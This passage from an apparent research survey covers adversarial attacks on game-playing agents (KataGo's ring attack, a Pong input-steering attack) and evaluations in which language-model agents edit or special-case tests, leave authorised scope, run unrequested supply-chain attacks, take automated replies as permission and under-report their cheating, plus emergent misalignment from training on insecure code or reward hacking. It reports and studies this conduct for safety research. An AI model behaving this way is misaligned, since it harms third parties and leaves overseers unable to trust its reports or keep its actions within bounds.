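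Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how often training produces a wrong goal. The experiments do show that this can happen even when the reward is correct.

### Training on the levels that go worst

A few unusual levels can correct a wrong goal, and regret-based training seeks them out by favouring levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this method in three grid worlds. One was the maze with the cheese usually in the corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, which the mouse could mistake for the goal. The third was a keys-and-chests game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in unusual ones. The share of unusual training levels varied across runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and additional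 runs used no unusual levels or only unusual ones.

The experiments compared ordinary training on random levels with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can fill the store with variations on a useful level.

Each method had two versions. To estimate regret, one took the highest score reached in a level during training as the best possible score. The other calculated the true maximum by solving the level with an algorithm, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

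Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be unusual in the key game, as in the corner maze, but only about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three games at every share of unusual levels tested above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. This is the strongest result in favour of the approach, but it relied on information that developers would rarely have.

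The methods failed when they had too few unusual levels. Prioritised replay can only repeat levels it has already drawn, and the main experiments restricted ACCEL to edits that could not turn an ordinary level into an unusual one. Without this restriction, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original training set contained no unusual levels.

Estimated regret caused a different failure in the key game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the highest score seen so far can be well below the true maximum. An agent that wastes its time on keys then appears to have little room for improvement, and the program chooses other levels. ACCEL also makes more levels like the ones it chooses, which seems to have made this error worse.

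### Opponents trained against a frozen agent

In these experiments, researchers changed the agent's surroundings to see what it would do. An attacker can instead search for surroundings where the agent fails. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using pairs of simulated robots in games where one robot's win is the other's loss. The attacker controls one robot and cannot alter the other's sensors or internal numbers.

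The attack begins by freezing the victim, so that it no longer learns. This matches common practice, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged. The attacker then trains an opponent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for beating this victim. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the opponent can treat it as part of the environment. If T gives the chance of each next situation after both players act, the opponent faces

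T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), with a_v drawn from the victim's policy π_v(· | s),

where s is the current situation and a_α and a_v are the two players' actions. A two-player game has become an ordinary learning problem for one player. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim works, only to be able to play against it many times.

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An attacker playing as the blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner generally failed to get past.

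The attacker's posture disrupted the runner by changing what it observed. Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner, which received a fixed, typical position in place of the opponent's real one. It won 99% of its games against the attacker, although it did worse than the ordinary runner against normal blockers. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so the attacker had found particular positions that disrupted the runner, rather than succeeding through strange behaviour alone.

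The method had limits. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than normal opponents did. Victims with four-legged bodies were also harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to these victims receiving fewer measurements of their opponent's body, which gave the attacker less to manipulate.

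Retraining the victim against a particular attacker protected it from that attacker. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new opponent that could beat it. The new opponent won by physically getting in the victim's way, so the retraining had at least stopped the original opponent's trick from working.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested a much stronger victim, KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

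The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal numbers. They trained an opposing program against a fixed copy of KataGo. When this program searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers started with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as their program improved.

The first successful opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer-Go scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Because the win could be dismissed as a quirk of the rules, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, then repeated the attack and found a second weakness. The new opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of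 stones and captures the ring before KataGo protects it.

Training the opponent for this ring attack, which researchers call the cyclic attack, took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats strong humans, so ranking players by strength does not predict who wins. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

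KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the strengthened versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker.

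| Attack | Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring | Barred from passing early | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained ring | Strengthened, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Two-stone gift | Strengthened, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained ring | Strengthened, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
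| Larger ring | Strengthened, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Ring with a small interior | After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Elongated ring | After nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |

The rates are not directly comparable, since the attackers and the amount of search differ, but they show that each defence left KataGo open to a new attack. The strengthened program never lost to the original ring attacker, and the defender from the nine-round experiment beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, beat that defender in 81% of games. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle.

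The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. More search also made the nine-round defender harder to attack, so the defences had some value, though none solved the problem.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The ring attack still worked, so the network design was not the cause. They consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never learn to correct its blind spots, because its opponents share them.

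### Making an agent serve the attacker's goal

In a game, an attacker benefits from beating an agent, but elsewhere an attacker may want the agent to do something specific. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, give the example of a self-driving vehicle that carries goods from a port to a sorting centre. A thief would gain much more by making the vehicle deliver the goods to them than by making it crash.

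Earlier attacks had mostly made agents fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that small changes to the screen image made agents play worse in four Atari games, under all three learning algorithms tested. A change designed against one agent often worked against another trained for the same game. Tretschk and colleagues wanted a series of such changes that would steer an agent, over many moves, toward a result the attacker chose.

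Tretschk and colleagues used Pong, a simple form of table tennis. Each victim had learned to win by getting the ball past the other player. The attacker's reward was 1 each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, whether or not this won the point. The researchers placed a second network, g, between the screen and the victim. For each screen image x, it computed a small change g(x), so that the victim received x + g(x). They then trained the two networks as one agent playing for the attacker's reward, but adjusted only g.

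The eight victims normally hit the middle fifth about 100 times in 40,000 frames, as a side effect of trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. The changes to the image were visible at the strength used, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they would not bother a human player.

The attack required a lot of access: the same game environment, control over everything the victim saw, and the victim's internal numbers during g's training. A simpler method chose a desired move and altered the image to produce it. This worked well on five of the victims but much less well on three that had trained for longer. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents an attack using large language models, cites a later method for inducing targeted behaviours.

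The attacker's goal was built into g, which fed the Pong agents false images that led them to make the moves the attacker wanted. The agents' networks never changed, so the attack was closer to deceiving them about the game than to giving them a new goal.

### Wrong goals and missing skills

The Go weakness looks like a failure of competence. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, its play doesn't fit any goal other than winning. It misjudges whether the stones are safe, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that its network fails to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognise. The robot runner's failure seems similar, since it collapses without competently doing anything else.

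Shah and colleagues' provisional test for capability is whether a little further tuning would produce good performance. The test gives a less clear answer for Go than for CoinRun. In the nine-round Go experiment, the defender quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, which might suggest that it already had most of the skill, but the learning did not carry over to slightly different rings. In CoinRun, a small amount of variety in training greatly improved the agent's pursuit of coins in new places, since it could already reach them and only had to learn to pursue them.

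An agent with exactly the right goal could still lose to the ring attack, so the best-documented attacks on small agents provide little direct support for the claim that deviation makes a system easier to attack. The connection to wrongly learned goals is an inference. If an agent reliably follows a proxy, anyone who can move the proxy can steer the agent. For example, an attacker can direct the maze agent by placing the yellow gem, or set the route between the spheres by controlling the partner bot.

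The anti-expert experiment comes closest to demonstrating this. The experimenters led a capable agent into repeated penalties by changing only its partner's route. But they were testing how the agent generalised, not pursuing an attacker's aim. Some proxies also cannot be moved. An attacker cannot move the right-hand end of a CoinRun level relative to the agent's start, for example, so they could predict where the agent would go but not redirect it.

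If the inference is correct, steering an agent by its proxy could take much less effort than the other attacks. The Pong attack required control of the agent's inputs, and the Go attack required extensive training against a copy of the victim. Here the attacker would only need to know the thing the agent follows and be able to move it. The agent would also remain competent, so it would arrive where the attacker wanted instead of failing on the way.

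## When do language-model agents break the rules of their task in tests?

Language-model agents break rules most often when honest attempts keep failing and the instructions do not clearly rule out other methods. Researchers study this by giving an agent a task it cannot complete honestly, or one with a tempting shortcut, and counting how often it cheats. Unlike the agents in CoinRun or Go, these agents receive their rules in words, so experimenters can forbid a shortcut and see whether the agent obeys. Measured cheating rates range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the task, and sometimes a single sentence in the prompt.

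### Tasks with no honest solution

An agent that passes an ordinary programming test may have done good work or cheated, and someone has to read its code to find out. An impossible task, which nobody can complete in the intended way, removes this doubt because an agent can pass only by cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains such tasks, made from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of faults from real software projects. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, it added a second test that required a different answer to the same question. The researchers ran each altered SWE-bench test on the correct repair and on the unrepaired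 program, and discarded the test if either one passed. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten attempts, with feedback on what had failed. The main prompt told them to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Agents cheated much less on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 did so on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

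The eight models cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that obeyed this ban but defeated its purpose. Some of their programs checked for the test's exact input and returned the expected answer. Others counted how often the test had called them and returned a different answer on the second call, or redefined "equals" so that a comparison always succeeded.

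Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones. Cheating in a complicated project also requires some understanding of it, so an agent may run out of attempts before it finds a shortcut.

Capability has a less consistent effect. Stronger models generally cheated more in these tests, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who tested models from all the frontier AI companies, found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks substantially increased specification gaming, and that models gamed their tasks more when they spent more effort on reasoning. These findings fit the argument that training reinforces whatever shortcuts earn reward, but they don't prove it, because the companies do not disclose their training tasks. The models may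 have learned particular exploits in training, or just a persistent style of reasoning that leads them to exploits.

### How much a prohibition helps

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the task description. All four prompts forbade modifying the tests, in capital letters. Under the loosest prompt, which also told the agent to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. That instruction gives the agent some excuse, since it could not satisfy both the tests and the description. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time under the second-loosest prompt, which left the instruction out.

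The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the description and not to shape its code to fit the test. With this prompt, GPT-5's rate of rule-breaking fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Telling the agent what to do when it was stuck seems to have helped, because a ban on editing the tests left every other shortcut open.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
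|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt replaces a loose one | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt replaces a loose one | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt replaces a loose one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Agent can end the run and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Agent can end the run and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

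On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, the stricter wording reduced cheating only modestly. The option to end the run reduced it far more for the two OpenAI models, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The strict prompt already told agents to stop, but without that option the harness kept reporting failed tests and requesting another attempt, so an agent that had found the contradiction had no way to act on it. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

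### Cheating in capability tests

Agents also cheat in tests not designed to catch cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models by having them search a simulated computer network for a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The models have to hack, but each exercise has a defined scope and a list of forbidden actions. The prompts in these tests did not encourage cheating, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the scope or takes a forbidden action to get the flag.

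The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the study, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software to see if it leaked the answer. The true rates are probably higher, because another language model counted the instances and may have missed some.

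One exercise was impossible because it had been misconfigured. The agent ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI reports no damage. The mistake had created the kind of impossible task that Zhong and colleagues designed deliberately, and the agent's cheating was considerably more serious than editing a test.

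When asked afterwards, the models often failed to mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of the cheating may come from honest misunderstanding of the rules. But in some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

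The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also found that agents can use their tools to cheat. Evaluators can't take the tools away, because the tests measure whether a model can use tools over many steps to debug software or find vulnerabilities. CAISI built an AI tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Unnoticed cheating could have inflated scores that people still rely on.

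### A measurement that cheating ruined

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's standard measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

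METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

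A hypothetical example shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails the other two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the cheating attempts are excluded, leaving four successes in six. The 50% horizon is shorter than 16 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two. How much longer is guesswork, because the collection has few, if any, longer tasks on which the model might start to fail. That is why the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is so far beyond the length of any task in the test.

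None of the three rules measures what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the tasks where the model cheated are much like the rest, and here it removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

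METR regards none of its figures as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but because of the cheating it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that their review changed none of its conclusions.

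Developers use tests of this kind to help decide which safeguards a model needs. They could release a dangerous model with too little protection if they counted its cheating as failure, or restrict a weaker model for a skill it does not have if they counted its cheating as success.

### An attack that nobody requested

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the intended victim is likely to install, so anyone else who installs it may receive the code too. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested whether models would attempt such an attack during a hacking exercise that did not call for it. Most of the researchers work at AISI, which ran the tests before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

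The instructions listed certain local networks as in scope. The list did not include the public internet, but the agent appeared to have access to it. Most runs began with a summary of a long series of failed attempts. Harnesses commonly generate such summaries when a model's working text grows too long, so the agent started as if it had already worked on the task for hours. The summary also listed suggested next steps, which did not include a supply-chain attack.

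No real systems were at risk, because other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the result of every command. AISI used 100 scenarios, ran each five times and allowed up to 200 turns per run. It also switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which are separate filters meant to block hacking. The results therefore describe the model's own tendencies. In the product that customers use, the filters would probably have stopped much of this behaviour.

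Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. In a typical attack, the agent decided that part of the target's software came from a real open-source project, wrote malicious code for that project, and submitted it under a false identity with a misleading description. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to set up an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

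Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They tested it on the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often broken the rules. The model carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it.

In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither of the older models ever did. The harness answered every question with the same automated line, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the agent took this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. The harness's designers bear some responsibility, since they could easily have provided a reply that refused anything outside the written scope. An outsider might also be able to get an agent to treat an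 equally vague message as permission, but the evaluation did not test that.

### Newer models and a replayed incident

AISI had built the evaluation after a real incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of an open-source project during one of its exercises. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the 100 scenarios on eight models. The rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly higher than in the earlier comparison, while GPT-5.5 stayed at zero.

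| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
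| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The right-hand column makes some of the low rates less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it saw obstacles, so it might well attack if the attack were easier. Claude Opus 4.8 is similar, and it often ran out of room for its working text before getting further.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, which might have been an honest mistake. To test this, they took the summary the agent was working from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

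Once the researchers had added about four statements to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 statements it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model gave the right answer when questioned but acted against it when working, so a mistake about the facts cannot explain its behavior. Five other models showed a similar gap, although the result partly depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Asking an agent whether it understands a limit therefore cannot establish that it will respect that limit.

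Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5, for instance, inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were only carelessness, some should have supported the opposite view. The explanation is tentative because it relies on what the models wrote about themselves and because the researchers knew little about how Anthropic trained them.

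### Objections to staged tests

These scenarios were deliberately contrived. AISI's instructions for writing them included guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, so the 29.2% figure cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, where GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

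The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better on everyday programming work and worse in the rare case where it has spent hours on a hacking task and run out of permitted ideas. The first kind of test is more useful to a company that wants to know how often its coding assistant will overstep. But even a rare failure matters if the resulting attack could reach everyone who installs a piece of software. Hopeless tasks also occur outside the laboratory, as AISI's misconfigured exercise showed, and AISI modelled its supply-chain scenarios on things agents had already done to real targets.

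Critics can also argue that the agents were interpreting vague rules generously rather than breaking them. This has some support, because adding the scope sentence, which says that everything unlisted is forbidden, cut GPT-6 Astra's rate on the worst scenarios from 52% to 8%. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on the instructions leaving this unsaid. Vagueness is a weaker explanation for the remaining 8%, and for an agent that edits tests despite an explicit ban. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that, in most of their settings, at least one model rarely gamed the task, which suggests that the instructions were clear enough to follow.

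Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model breaks the rules, so no single rate is a fixed property of the model. METR likewise warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. Comparisons between models under the same prompt are more reliable than absolute rates, though a different prompt could change those comparisons too. This sensitivity is also a practical concern, because users write instructions without testing them, and few would think to add that anything not listed is out of scope.

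The hardest objection to answer is that the models often suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the others. An agent may attack targets more freely if it believes they are imaginary, and Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. But they argue that the attack violated the instructions whether or not the target was real, and that the agent sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Its evidence for a simulation was also sometimes wrong, as when it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

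Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, raised this possibility much more often. They may have become better behaved or better at noticing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell which. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough to be detected. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

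## Does learning to cheat change how a model behaves elsewhere?

Learning to cheat sometimes makes a language model behave worse in situations unrelated to its training tasks, but the effect varies greatly between models and training methods. If learning to game its tests also makes a model help intruders or sabotage code, attackers can exploit that fault in its training. Researchers began studying this question after a discovery about insecure code.

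### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security weakness. The user had not asked for the weakness and the assistant did not mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

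Two control experiments help identify the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Because the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone could not explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that models became misaligned when the assistant's behaviour was hard to explain without assuming bad intentions.

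The size of the effect depends on the questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on one set of eight questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, training each on secure and insecure code with two random seeds (starting points for the randomness in training). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with only one. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the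 person down with a gun.

Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. This is consistent with the idea that large models are more susceptible, though other results below fit it less well.

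### Misalignment that needs a cue

Some models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. The original study included one such case, and Dubiński and colleagues produced several more. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

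Diluting the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had the same result. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked it to write them as Python text. The control with the security class had seemed reassuring, but it also had a hidden effect in GPT-4.1, whose answers were misaligned 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar remark about preparing a class. This effect was almost absent in GPT-4o.

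These cues arose by accident, but an attacker could also plant one. A developer who gets a clean result on standard questions learns little about how the model will behave on prompts that resemble the bad part of its training data, and those are most of the prompts a coding agent reads.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many sorts of people, and later training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. Under this explanation, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes it, each example of sabotaged code is evidence that the assistant is malicious or means to hurt the user. Training on these examples strengthens those traits, which then show up in answers on any subject.

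OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found support for this inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of separate features, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then artificially strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

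Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate advice. A reward carries far less information than a written example of bad behaviour, yet the effect still appeared. This suggests that the model already had a representation of a bad character, which training only had to activate. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

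Later experiments suggest the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. A model may need to be trained to answer as such a character, rather than just trained on text about one.

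The persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, and the fishing-trip result shows that a model can have different characters for different prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein instead argue that the models were trained for too long. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. This explains when the effect arises but not why extra training on bad code should produce violent fantasies, so overtraining seems compatible with the persona account.

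### From bad code to cheating

Insecure code harms the user, but gaming a test may harm nobody. Taylor and colleagues asked in 2025 whether training a model on harmless cheating would have the same effect. Their dataset, School of Reward Hacks, consists of simple conversations in which the assistant exploits the way someone will judge its work, often on tasks unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models fine-tuned on this dataset also cheated on new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

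The spread from one kind of cheating to another is the better supported of these two effects. For example, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on cheating that caused only minor harm raised its rate of cheating on tasks where cheating would cause serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes such a spread easier.

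Wang and colleagues also looked for wider effects in GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, and in a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat about 80% of the time. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they were more likely than honest versions to claim results from tools they could not use, and to remove safety oversight when it got in the way of a target they had to meet.

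Anthropic reported a much stronger effect in November 2025. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding tasks became misaligned on every evaluation, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Outsiders could not check this directly because they had no access to the model's internal numbers or the training tasks.

### The UK replication

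Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with materials that anyone can inspect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. They trained the models on competitive programming problems, excluding the easy ones, and most of the reward came from passing the tests.

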